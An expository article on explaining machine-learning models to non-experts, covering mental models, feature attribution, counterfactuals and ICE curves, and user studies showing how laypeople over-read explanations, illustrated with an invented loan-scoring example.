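# Explaining machine-learning models to people who did not build them

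## Mental models and the main kinds of explanation

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer. Those rules can involve millions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal why a bank customer got a particular score. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to explain such results, usually with a chart, a heatmap or a sentence. Engineers developed most of its methods to inspect their own models. Regulators and researchers have since pressed companies to explain automated decisions to end users too. End users are people, such as doctors and loan applicants, who use a model's output or are affected by it but did not build the model.

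An explanation that is useful to an engineer can mislead an applicant. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores requests for a higher credit-card limit. One explanation listed each fact about an applicant with a positive or negative number for its contribution to the score. A participant noticed three negative numbers and concluded that those values "were low and we need to increase them". Four of the nine reasoned this way. But a negative number means that the applicant's current value lowered this score, and does not show whether a higher value would raise it. If a model favours people with about three loans, an applicant with none and an applicant with six can both get a negative number for loans, yet only the applicant with none would gain by taking one out. *Critical Empirical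 Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reported in its preliminary results that people similarly mistook scores of this type for a guide to what they should change.

The participants generally read the numbers correctly. They made mistakes because they had to guess how such a list works, and their guesses were plausible but wrong.

### Mental models

In psychology, a mental model is a person's internal picture of what a system does and how it works, which the person uses to predict its behaviour. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that the result can guide a decision. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of gears and shafts that forecast the tides without resembling the earth,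 the moon or the sea. In Johnson-Laird's later theory, a mental model matches the structure of the situation as far as possible, not just its outputs.

In the 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman distinguishes a person's mental model from the conceptual model, the accurate and complete description that a designer or teacher draws up. A mental model only has to work well enough. Norman watched experienced people use pocket calculators and found that they pressed the clear button several times before every problem. Only one type of calculator needed this, but the habit did no harm on the others and spared people from remembering which was which. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people confuse similar devices with one another. A loan applicant who has dealt with human loan officers and another bank's app probably expects a new scoring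 model to work like a blend of the two.

Researchers who study software divide mental models into functional and structural ones. A person with a functional model knows what the system does and how to use it, while a structural model also includes how and why the system works. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice with a functional model who believes that a computer remembers typed text once someone presses "save". The novice can correctly predict that switching off too early loses the work, without knowing anything about disks or memory. For a loan score, functional knowledge includes knowing that late payments lower it. Structural knowledge includes knowing that the model learned its weights from past borrowers and which facts about them it received.

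Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether structural knowledge makes people more careful. They recruited 48 people who had little experience of AI writing assistants. The functional group watched a video on how to use such an assistant, and the structural group watched one that also covered how it works. Everyone then wrote a cover letter with an assistant whose suggestions included planted spelling and grammar mistakes. The structural group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect that this group trusted the assistant too much. A pilot with eight people had the opposite result, with errors in 11% of the suggestions that the structural group accepted, against 22% in the functional group. This is weak evidence that structural knowledge does harm, but it does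 count against assuming that better understanding guarantees better oversight.

The division also leaves out two forms that mental models can take: analogies and human-like characters. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez et al., 2026) found both in a review of 88 studies that tried to draw out people's mental models of AI systems.

### The kinds of explanation

An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour overall. Most of the kinds below are local, and an invented lender can illustrate them all. The lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the lender approves those who score 50 or above. The average applicant scores 45, and one applicant has scored 31.

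*Feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. The common method SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among cooperating players, and treats the features as the players. Suppose a model scores applicants using only income and missed payments. The starting point is the average score, 45, when neither feature is known. Fixing one applicant's income alone gives 50 on average, fixing the missed payments alone gives 30, and fixing both gives the applicant's actual score, 31. Income therefore adds 5 points if it is fixed first and 1 if it is fixed second, an average of 3. Missed payments remove 15 points if fixed first and 19 if fixed second, an average of 17. Adding these contributions to the starting point gives the actual score, 45 + 3 − 17 = 31. With more features, the method averages over every possible order.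 This work grows exponentially with the number of features, so in practice software approximates the result. LIME, also common, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as the contributions.

A *saliency map* is feature attribution for images, a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the output. If the lender's model also read a scan of a payslip, the map might highlight the line with the net pay. Some methods cover parts of the image and record how much the output changes. Others calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if each pixel were altered slightly.

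A *counterfactual explanation* describes changes to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced the form with the example of a loan applicant who is refused on an income of £30,000 a year but would have been accepted on £45,000. To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the input closest to the real one for which the model gives the other answer. Somebody has to define "closest" by choosing, for example, how many pounds of income count as the same distance as one missed payment. Several counterfactuals usually exist, and Wachter and colleagues argue that a varied set will often help people more than the single nearest one.

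An *individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve* plots one applicant's score as one feature varies across its range and all the others stay fixed. It shows directly whether a higher income would have raised this applicant's score, which a list of attributions does not. Averaging the curves of many applicants produces a partial dependence plot, which is a global explanation.

*Example-based explanations* show similar or contrasting cases, such as three past applicants with nearly the same record and what became of their loans. A more technical version looks for influential training examples, which are the past records that would most change the model's error on this case if given more weight in training. The two versions can select very different cases. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an insurer that hoped to show drivers which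 similar drivers had influenced their premium. The insurer found that many of the influential records were outliers that were influential for every driver but not similar to any of the others.

*Concept-based explanations* use terms that people in the field already use, such as anatomical landmarks in medicine or "unstable income" in lending. The best-known method, TCAV, collects examples of a concept, finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates them from random examples, and measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that direction.

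### What builders use explanations for, and what they know

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. The main readers of local explanations were the engineers and data scientists who had trained the models, and feature attribution was by far the most popular kind. Even at a firm that supplied Shapley values to lenders, risk analysts and loan officers saw the scores but applicants did not. The interviews date from 2019, so practice may have changed since. They fit an observation Wachter and colleagues made two years earlier, that research on explanations concentrated on debugging and on approximations for programmers.

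Builders mostly want to find bugs, especially cases where the model gets the right answer from the wrong cue. One company in the interviews analysed video of drivers' faces. Its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people who smile tend to raise their cheeks. The company accepted the use of the mouth in its smile detector, but in the cheek detector it was a fault. An engineer who knows what the labels meant and which expressions occur together in the training videos can see this fault in a heatmap, but a driver would see only a highlighted patch on a face.

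Besides knowing the training data, the engineer has the advantage of knowing the attribution method's baseline and assumptions. Attribution scores depend on the baseline, which is the reference against which the method measures contributions. Measured against the average of all applicants, the scores of the applicant above add up to a deficit of 14 points. If the lender compares with successful applicants instead, and they average 60, the scores add up to a deficit of 29, and every number on the list may change. SHAP also requires a substitute value for any feature it treats as unknown. Some versions use values from other applicants, which can produce combinations of features that no real person could have.

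People who build models can misread explanations too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published applied papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score, which is close to the error that the card applicants made. It is also unclear how much explanations help people build models. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence of improvement, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

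Builders also struggle to explain a model to people who don't share their knowledge. In *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues (2025) asked 124 participants in a graduate course to explain a model that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. The intended readers included nurses, physicians and patients. Most participants could run the explanation software without trouble, but the researchers judged most of the results inscrutable to non-technical readers. One participant offered pictures of the network's internal layers. The participants were students, and a product team with a designer may do better, but their mistake was natural because the output made sense to the person who produced it.

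### Three mismatches

Explanations for end users can go wrong in three places, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Explanations are supposed to close the gap between a user's mental model and the actual model. For example, a loan applicant may believe that the lender's model weighs job titles when it never receives them. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that people fill holes in their understanding of a machine by imagining what a person would have done in its place. An applicant might then expect leniency for a payment missed during an illness, as they might from a loan officer, although the model has no input for illness. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment which found that even students of AI imagine a person in the machine's place.

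An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model does, and its plausibility is how reasonable it looks to the reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing the two. They imagine a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. The judge cannot tell from reading the account that it is unfaithful, because that would require already knowing how the model reached its prediction, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation.

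An explanation can help users make better decisions even if it misdescribes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, though every highlight misdescribed the model. Any explanation simpler than the model loses some accuracy, so they propose judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Measuring those degrees is still an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe the model's reasoning directly and that the indirect tests they use rest on different assumptions.

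The card applicants' error is an example of the gap **between what the explanation contains and what the user takes from it**. Every explanation has an explanatory scope, the set of conclusions it can support, and the limits of that scope are rarely visible. Johnson-Laird and Ragni's work suggests why people draw conclusions outside it. Quick, intuitive mental models represent what is true and leave out what is false, which leads people to make confident mistakes even in short verbal puzzles. On this account, a reader of a feature list would picture the features and their scores but not the questions the list leaves open.

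This mismatch can remain even when an explanation is perfectly faithful to the model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) used models so simple that the explanations matched them exactly. They showed 200 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four kinds of explanation of a health-risk prediction. For each kind, participants judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it left open, with "cannot infer" among the possible answers. On the settled statements, 68% were right about a chart of feature importance and 85% about a plot of how two features move the prediction. On the statements left open, at most 39% were right, with counterfactual explanations. Offering "true" and "false" as answers may have exaggerated the problem by inviting people to pick one. But three of the nine people in the credit-card interviews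 also read too much into an explanation when answering an open-ended question. When the interviewer asked what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50, they took the answer from the plus and minus signs in the feature list. In the 2023 study, participants who read too much into the feature-importance chart were also more confident than those who recognised its limits, so users' confidence that they understand an explanation is poor evidence that they do.

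## Finding out what users believe and what they need to decide

A loan applicant who has misread a draft explanation may well still tell the designer that it is clear. It is safer to write down, before drafting anything, who the user is, what that person has to decide and what the explanation is for. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* that the purpose often stays unstated, and that systems then provide something other than what users need.

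The invented lender's score of 31 could matter to several people for different reasons. A loan officer checking the model's advice before signing the refusal needs to know what the model could have missed in the file. An applicant who contests the refusal needs to see which facts went into the score, because one of them may be wrong. Another who accepts it wants to know what to change before applying again. A manager looking for faults in the model can learn little from one refusal and needs to find a pattern across hundreds.

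The purpose also determines which of the user's beliefs are worth finding out. An applicant who wrongly thinks the model considers job titles may waste an appeal arguing about theirs. For the loan officer, the more important beliefs are about where the model will fail.

### Drawing out a mental model

Researchers call this step elicitation: getting a person's mental model into a form that others can examine. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish four families of methods. The researcher can lead the conversation, as in an interview, or let the participant lead, as in thinking aloud. Participants can also make something, such as a drawing, or give structured judgements, such as predictions and questionnaire answers.

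Interviews let a researcher follow up unexpected answers. But people can report only what they notice and remember, and some will make up a theory on the spot when asked for one. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, for example, two of every five suggestions contained a planted mistake. Most participants told the interviewer that they had noticed mistakes and had avoided or corrected them. Nobody described leaving one in, but some people appear to have done so, judging by the software's logs.

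Thinking aloud depends less on memory, because participants say what they are thinking while they do the task. It can still miss judgements made too quickly to put into words, and talking may change how people work. In a variant called teach-back, participants explain the system as if to a learner, which can expose gaps in their understanding that an interviewer would not think to ask about. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) combined interviews with thinking aloud because mental models can be hard to elicit.

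Drawing suits people who can picture a system more easily than they can describe it. Lee and Lee, cited by Sanchez and colleagues, had people draw the surroundings of a voice assistant such as Alexa. A drawing works well for showing what parts people think a system has and how they think those parts connect, but it leaves out much of what matters for a score. An applicant might draw an arrow from "income" to "decision" without showing whether more income always helps.

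Prediction tasks are more demanding. In forward simulation, people see a new input and predict what the model will do with it. A single question of this kind can reveal a dangerous belief. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who thinks that an AI coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software which files to skip. The programmer may then unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company. Asking "would the agent be able to open this file?" would reveal the mistake, while a general conversation about the agent might not. But a correct prediction does not reveal the reasoning behind it. Someone who predicts that a rich applicant will get a loan may be judging the applicant as a human loan officer would.

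Questionnaires are cheap to run and their answers are easy to compare, but they cover only the beliefs their designer thought of, and their wording can mislead. Rismani and colleagues asked participants whether it was true that their assistant "does not rely on AI". The group that watched the longer, more technical video did worse on this item than the other group. Interviews later confirmed that everyone knew the assistant used AI, so the researchers suspect that people overlooked the "not".

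How people use a system is also evidence of what they believe about it. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that records of how people play a game can add to what they consciously report. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) based a test on this idea in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants answered questions about speech in a foreign language and could either accept a machine translation or request a professional one. People who understand the system's weaknesses should request the professional version mainly when the machine has made a mistake. Participants improved at this with practice, especially if they knew some of the language, but they relied mainly on surface signs of error. Many of them would presumably have accepted a fluent mistranslation, and their choices alone would not have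 shown why.

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a review of 88 studies, found that the type of system and the habits of each research community influenced the choice of method more than theory did, particularly in work on explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance systems. Researchers mostly did not choose a method to suit the kind of mental model they wanted to study. The review also found that some studies aim to evaluate people's understanding of one particular system, while others aim to collect lay theories about a whole class of systems. A lender that used a questionnaire from the second kind of study would learn what applicants think of AI in general, but perhaps nothing about what they think goes into the lender's own score.

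Results from different methods are therefore hard to compare, as Sanchez and colleagues warn. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) is more optimistic, citing evidence that different methods can converge on the same mental model. Without settling this dispute, a design team can use two methods with different weaknesses, such as interviewing users and asking them to predict what the model will do in a few cases, and look closely at anyone whose predictions contradict what they said.

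### When the output is a surprise

An applicant who expected a refusal may need a different explanation from one who expected approval, even if both scored 31. When people explain an event to each other, they often address what the listener expected to happen instead. Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, tested whether explanations of software should do the same. They showed 181 people the output of a program that sorts texts into classes, along with an explanation. Factual explanations gave the reasons for the class the program chose, while counterfactual ones explained why it chose that class instead of another. This is a looser use of "counterfactual" than Wachter's.

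Riveiro and Thill predicted that factual explanations would suit outputs that users expected, and that counterfactual explanations would suit outputs that surprised them. The first prediction was right. For surprising outputs, neither kind seemed appropriate, although counterfactual explanations appeared to contain some of what users needed.

In a follow-up study, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people what they would want to know. One group chose from a list and another answered in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted to know which features of the text had led to the result. When the output was a surprise, the people choosing from the list agreed less with one another. The free answers leaned slightly towards a mechanistic explanation, an account of how the system's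 inner workings had produced the output.

The question format may explain part of this difference. *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024) lists the options as factual, counterfactual, hybrid, other information and no explanation. If that list is complete, there was no specific option for people who wanted to know about the inner workings. The free-text group was also fairly small, at 55 people.

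Based on these findings, a lender could ask applicants what result they expect and keep the explanation brief when they are right. It is harder to know what to tell applicants who expected approval but were refused, though they probably want an explanation most. Riveiro and Thill's participants were judging scenarios about a text classifier, and people may want something different when their own loan is at stake.

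The lender could give that applicant a description of the inner workings, which the free answers tended to favour. Rismani and colleagues' experiment suggests that this might teach the applicant something without much changing what they do. The structural group's video lasted about nine minutes and the functional group's about four. The extra time covered how a language model generates suggestions, how the software filters them and how the user's text and instructions affect them. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how many instructions they gave the assistant. Two of the researchers rated the letters and found no significant difference in relevance, flow or tone.

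The structural group's extra grammatical errors are the main exception. That group included fewer native English speakers (42% against 67%), although the researchers found no sign that this accounted for the result. The group's higher rating for ease of use is less certain, because it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of ratings they compared. With 24 people in each group, they could also have missed modest differences in behaviour.

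The effect was probably weak because knowing how a language model produces text does little to help people spot a misspelt word. Telling them that two in five suggestions contained a mistake might have been more useful. In interviews, participants from both groups said they felt in control because the interface let them request suggestions when they wanted them and reject unwanted ones.

### What clinicians valued

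Doctors and nurses can check a model's output against their own knowledge, so their needs may differ from a loan applicant's. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation in a study of 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres. The model estimated a ward patient's risk of dying or moving to intensive care within 24 hours. It used 55 kinds of data, and the researchers had trained it on 284,302 hospital admissions.

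Each participant worked through five synthetic patient cases. For each case, they first read a table of the patient's measurements and ranked the five that seemed most important for the patient's risk. They then saw three explanations one at a time, in random order, and could change their ranking after each. The attribution explanation scored individual measurements, such as the amount of oxygen the patient was receiving 26 hours after admission. The counterfactual explanation showed an alternative course for a few measurements, such as a lower heart rate and higher blood pressure, that would have brought the patient below the high-risk threshold. The rule explanation listed conditions that were enough to keep the prediction high almost regardless of the other data, such as a combination of high values for lactate, oxygen, breathing rate and heart rate.

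Participants used a scale from −2 to +2 to rate how much they agreed with statements about each explanation. The last row of the table shows how many places in the ranking participants changed.

| Average response per case | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
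| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution scored highest on every measure, and its lead was statistically significant after adjustment for factors such as the order of the explanations. But the lead was small, about a fifth of a point on the rating scales. When participants rated each kind of explanation again at the end, attribution no longer had a significant lead on trust or understanding.

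Brown and colleagues recommend attribution as the main kind of explanation for clinical systems, but the design of their study may have favoured it. The attribution display covered five to seven measurements, while the other two displays averaged just under four. The task was to rank measurements by importance, and an attribution explanation is already a list of measurements with importance scores. A task such as choosing a treatment might have favoured another kind of explanation.

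The ratings also don't show whether the explanations helped. The model had flagged all five patients as high-risk, and a clinician on the research team had confirmed that they looked high-risk. Participants therefore never saw an obvious false alarm, so the study could not show whether their added trust would have lasted after one. Participants also rated their own understanding, but the researchers did not test it.

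Of the 39 participants, 30 wanted only the few most important measurements instead of the full list, and 18 wanted to see more than one kind of explanation together. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them than before, while nurses' views did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow fixed protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do next. If that is right, a hospital should ask the two groups separately what they need, even when they use the same model.

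### Starting from the user's own reasoning

Naveed and colleagues use elicitation to decide what an explanation should cover. Their example is software that flags fake product reviews for online shoppers. Explanations for this kind of software commonly highlight the words that most influenced the classifier, but those words often mean little to a shopper because genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary.

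The MIND-X design method starts from two models. The AI domain model is the trained classifier. The user domain model describes how people themselves judge the matter, in this case what makes them think a review is fake. A component between the two, the domain explanation agent, turns the classifier's verdict into an explanation in the users' own terms. The designers then state what the explanation is for, a second agent adapts it to that purpose and audience, and users evaluate the result.

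To build the user domain model, the researchers interviewed ten people and had them think aloud while judging real and fake reviews. They trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses. They were suspicious of long descriptions, contradictions, repeated recommendations and studio-quality photos. All ten had university degrees and seven were in computing or a related field, so other shoppers may look for different signs.

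The researchers put these cues into written instructions for ChatGPT, the mediating component. ChatGPT had to classify a review, then link each cue to the impression it makes on people and to the verdict. A second set of instructions turned this output into a short explanation for shoppers. One explanation described it as a contradiction that the reviewer had bought the toy for a daughter's Christmas and also for a son's birthday. Shoppers can easily understand this point and check it against the review, but it may not be a contradiction, because a parent of two could have bought the toy twice.

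This demonstration left out the separately trained classifier, an important part of the method. ChatGPT produced both the verdict and the explanation. It was also instructed to judge reviews by cues like those from the interviews, so the users' beliefs may have influenced the verdicts as well as the wording. With an independent classifier, the mediating component would have to connect those cues to a model that might not use them, so an explanation that seemed familiar to users could be untrue.

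In the evaluation, 166 online shoppers compared these written explanations with highlighted words for six reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), the written explanations averaged 1.31 for being understandable, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for helping with the decision. The preference is too strong to be explained by chance, but each separate score adds little information to the others. Ratings for satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated, which suggests that people formed one overall impression and repeated it. The highlighting also came from a different classifier, so the two kinds of explanation described different models.

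The researchers did not measure whether shoppers became better at spotting fakes, or whether the explanations were faithful. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so its explanations never persuaded anyone of a wrong answer. This matters because shoppers' own cues are unreliable. One interviewee believed that fake reviews were long and polished until she or he saw the correct answers. An explanation based on that belief would have sounded reasonable to this shopper and reinforced the mistake.

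Some participants asked for a short written explanation combined with a few highlighted words. One wanted a note beside each highlight "saying why they are relevant". Naveed and colleagues favour this combination because readers can check the written explanation against the highlights. They also propose testing how well every explanation fits the model's decision procedure and, separately, how well it fits the evidence in the review.

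## Matching the explanation to the user's question

Once a lender knows what its applicants want to find out, it has to choose an explanation that contains the answer. A refused applicant may ask which facts mattered most, whether a particular fact helped or hurt, what would happen if its value rose, and what to change before applying again. Attribution, counterfactual explanations and ICE curves each contain the answers to only some of these questions.

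In their credit-card interviews, Xuan and colleagues asked each participant all four questions about each of the three explanations. The table shows which questions an applicant can answer with each explanation. The number in brackets after each "no" is how many of the nine participants drew a conclusion from the explanation anyway.

| The applicant's question | Attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
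|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts mattered most to my score? | Yes | No (7) | No (9) |
| Did this fact help or hurt me? | Yes | No (4) | No (6) |
| What if it rose and nothing else changed? | No (4) | No (1) | Yes |
| What could I change to reach the pass mark? | No (3) | Yes | Yes |

### A worked example

To see where the gaps come from, suppose a lender adds up points for each fact about an applicant, and that having 1, 2, 3 or 4 open loans earns 2, 12, 4 or 2 points, respectively. If all four cases are equally common, the average is 5 points. In an additive score like this one, a fact's contribution is the points the applicant earned for it minus the average for that fact.

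| Open loans | Points | Contribution | Effect of one more loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | +10 |
| 2 | 12 | +7 | −8 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | not defined here |

An applicant with three loans would lose 2 points by taking out another, and an applicant with one loan would gain 10, though both see a negative number. Applicants can't work out the effect of a change from the size of the number either. Those with one loan and those with four both see −3, but an applicant with four would gain 2 points by paying one off.

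The contribution compares the applicant with other people, while the question "what if it rose?" compares the applicant with a changed version of themselves. For some facts, the two comparisons agree. If a model always gives more points for a higher rate of on-time payments, anyone with a negative contribution from that rate would gain by raising it. People who treat minus signs as advice will therefore often be right, which is probably one reason they keep doing it.

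An ICE curve for loans has the same shape as the points column, so an applicant can read off the effect of one more loan. But the curve does not show how many loans other people have. If nearly every applicant had one or four loans, the average number of points for loans would fall to about 2, and three loans would contribute about +2 instead of −1, but the curve would stay the same. A curve's steepness also does not show which fact mattered most. The curve for payment record may be very steep, but payment record contributes zero for an applicant who earns the average number of points for it.

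A counterfactual doesn't show which factor lowered the score most, whether a larger change would help more, or which other changes would also work. Suppose an applicant with one loan scores 42, where the average is 45 and the pass mark is 50. Relative to the average, loans contribute −3, late payments −12 and income +12. A second loan would raise the score to 52, so the lender might write that the applicant would have passed with two open loans. The applicant could easily conclude that loans were the main problem, although late payments lowered the score four times as much. The applicant might also expect three loans to be better still, but they would raise the score to only 44. And if £4,000 more income would add 8 points, the lender could just as truthfully have named income, the only factor already in the applicant's favour.

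### What participants inferred

The nine participants had all applied for a credit card before. They looked at the profile of an applicant who scored 31, below the 50 required for approval, and had two minutes with each explanation before the questions began. A small neural network calculated the scores from six facts, including the number of loans and the rate of on-time payments.

Participants guessed at what the counterfactual and the ICE curves left out, as they did with the attribution chart. Seven assumed that the facts in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four inferred how a fact had affected the result from the direction of its change, including one who reasoned that a fact that needs to increase "must have contributed negatively to the result before". All nine ranked the facts by the slope or shape of their ICE curves.

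All nine also assumed that one applicant's curves would hold for other applicants. This is true of the invented score, which adds 10 points for a second loan for every applicant. But a neural network can learn interactions between facts, so it might add points for a second loan only if the applicant has no late payments.

Interactions also make it risky to add up the gains from several curves, as participants did to work out how the applicant could reach 50. Each curve holds all the other facts fixed, so the sum is reliable only if the facts do not interact. Xuan and colleagues nevertheless count adding up gains as a supported use of ICE curves.

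Xuan and colleagues call explanations like these *leaky*, a term borrowed from programming, where a leaky abstraction is a simplification that works until the user needs a detail it hides. An attribution chart hides the comparison with other applicants. Whether this makes the chart leaky depends on the user's question. The chart is adequate for someone who wants to know which facts mattered most, but someone who wants to know what another loan would do needs the hidden comparison and will tend to guess at it.

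Nine people are too few to show how common each mistake is. The interviews may also have encouraged guessing, because asking a question implies that it has an answer. The 2023 study of health-risk predictions is less open to this objection, since Xuan and colleagues offered "cannot infer" as an answer every time.

In one counterfactual from that study, a person would have had a low predicted risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 29. Participants then judged whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of seven factors in this person's result. For the counterfactuals, 39% correctly answered "cannot infer", barely more than the 33% expected from random guessing among the three answers. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was the right answer four times. They were only slightly less confident about the statements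 that the explanation left open, averaging 67 out of 100, than about those it settled, where they averaged 72.

Understanding an explanation did not keep participants from over-reading it. Those who did well on the settled statements did no better than the others on the open ones. The researchers also conclude that the explanations people understand best are the most misleading, but this is less well supported, and the results bear it out only in part. Participants understood the importance chart and the plot of two features better than the counterfactual, and over-read them more. But they also over-read the model itself, shown as a decision tree or an equation, more than the counterfactual, even though they understood it worst, with 50% right on the settled statements. The statements also differed from one explanation to the next, so some may have been harder.

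### Adding more explanations

One possible remedy is to show several explanations together. Xuan and colleagues suggested this in 2023, reasoning that people would not need to guess at importance from a counterfactual if an importance chart were shown beside it. They tried it in the 2026 interviews, where participants saw the three explanations one at a time and then all together on one dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions.

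Participants often picked a favourite explanation and used the others to support it. One had ranked the facts by their ICE curves, saw that the attribution chart seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation that the method was sound. Another concluded that the number of loans had helped the applicant, because it was at the peak of its curve and the counterfactual did not mention it. The peak alone would justify this conclusion for an additive score, where the highest possible number of points cannot be below the average, but it might not for a neural network. The omission from the counterfactual proves nothing in either case. A third participant could not see "what the decrease and increase are for" in the attribution chart and kept using the ICE curves for questions that the curves could not settle.

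Participants then asked a chatbot their own questions. A language model chose the explanation for each question, and ordinary software calculated it, which reduced the risk of invented numbers. People got the relevant explanation without having to look for it, but often kept their earlier misreading. One participant saw a ranking of the facts for the model as a whole and could not understand why it differed from the ranking for a single applicant. Another read about attributions and still believed that the facts in a counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot had given the right information but had not pointed out what was wrong with the earlier conclusion. In a later test with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues had more success with a chatbot that did point this out.

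These results are a reason to choose an explanation that answers the user's question before adding others. A refused applicant who wants to reapply needs a counterfactual or an ICE curve. Adding an attribution chart might not help the applicant, who could misread its minus signs.

### Feeling that one knows the model

An applicant may see only one explanation, but loan officers see many and may come to feel that they understand the model. Psychologists have found that people commonly believe they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it, an error called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of a model also produce this illusion.

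The participants played private lenders on a loan platform and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red shading marked facts that had raised the prediction, and blue marked facts that had lowered it. Pointing at a cell showed the exact SHAP contribution. Participants could also load more requests, or make up an applicant and see the model's prediction. Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online on their own.

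Everyone rated their own understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features.

| Average rating of own understanding | With a moderator | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test with eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
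| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the test questions asked which of five risk bands the model would predict for a new applicant. The other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. On average, people in the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight right and those online got 2.66. Both groups did better than the 1.86 expected from guessing, but they had learned much less than they thought.

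The moderated group became less confident as soon as they had to write an explanation, as the theory predicts. The online group became less confident only when they saw their results. They had spent less than four minutes exploring the table, compared with almost ten in the moderated group. Asking users to explain the model back may therefore correct the illusion of understanding only in those who make a real effort.

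The study cannot show whether the explanations improved people's actual understanding, because everyone who took the test had seen them. The small rise in confidence, from 4.33 to 4.75, could be partly due to the extra time people had spent with the predictions.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments show how they went wrong. They looked for rules that always applied and noticed the exceptions, but over- or underestimated how much the features interacted. Some assumed that increasing a feature's value would always push the prediction the same way, and judged the model's behaviour "illogical" when they found a case where it did not. They would presumably have said the same of the invented loan score, in which a second loan helps and a third does harm.

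### The model and the world

A correct answer about the model can still be bad advice. An ICE curve might show that two loans score better than one if nothing else changes. But the model in the credit-card interviews also used the number of months since the applicant last applied for credit. Anyone who applied for a second loan would reset that number to zero, so their score could fall.

People may also assume that anything that changes a model's prediction also causes the outcome. This mistake matters less for a loan applicant, because the lender bases its decision on the score. But a patient with a high predicted risk of diabetes wants to avoid the disease, and changing a measurement that is only correlated with diabetes would lower the prediction without making the disease less likely.

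*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a toolkit for designing explanations, lists an "illusion of causality" among the drawbacks of feature attribution and advises designers to warn users about it. The toolkit is built around twelve forms of explanation that people can read without technical knowledge. To study these forms, the researchers mocked them up on cards for four tasks in health, safety, finance and education, then interviewed 32 laypeople, who selected and sorted the cards.

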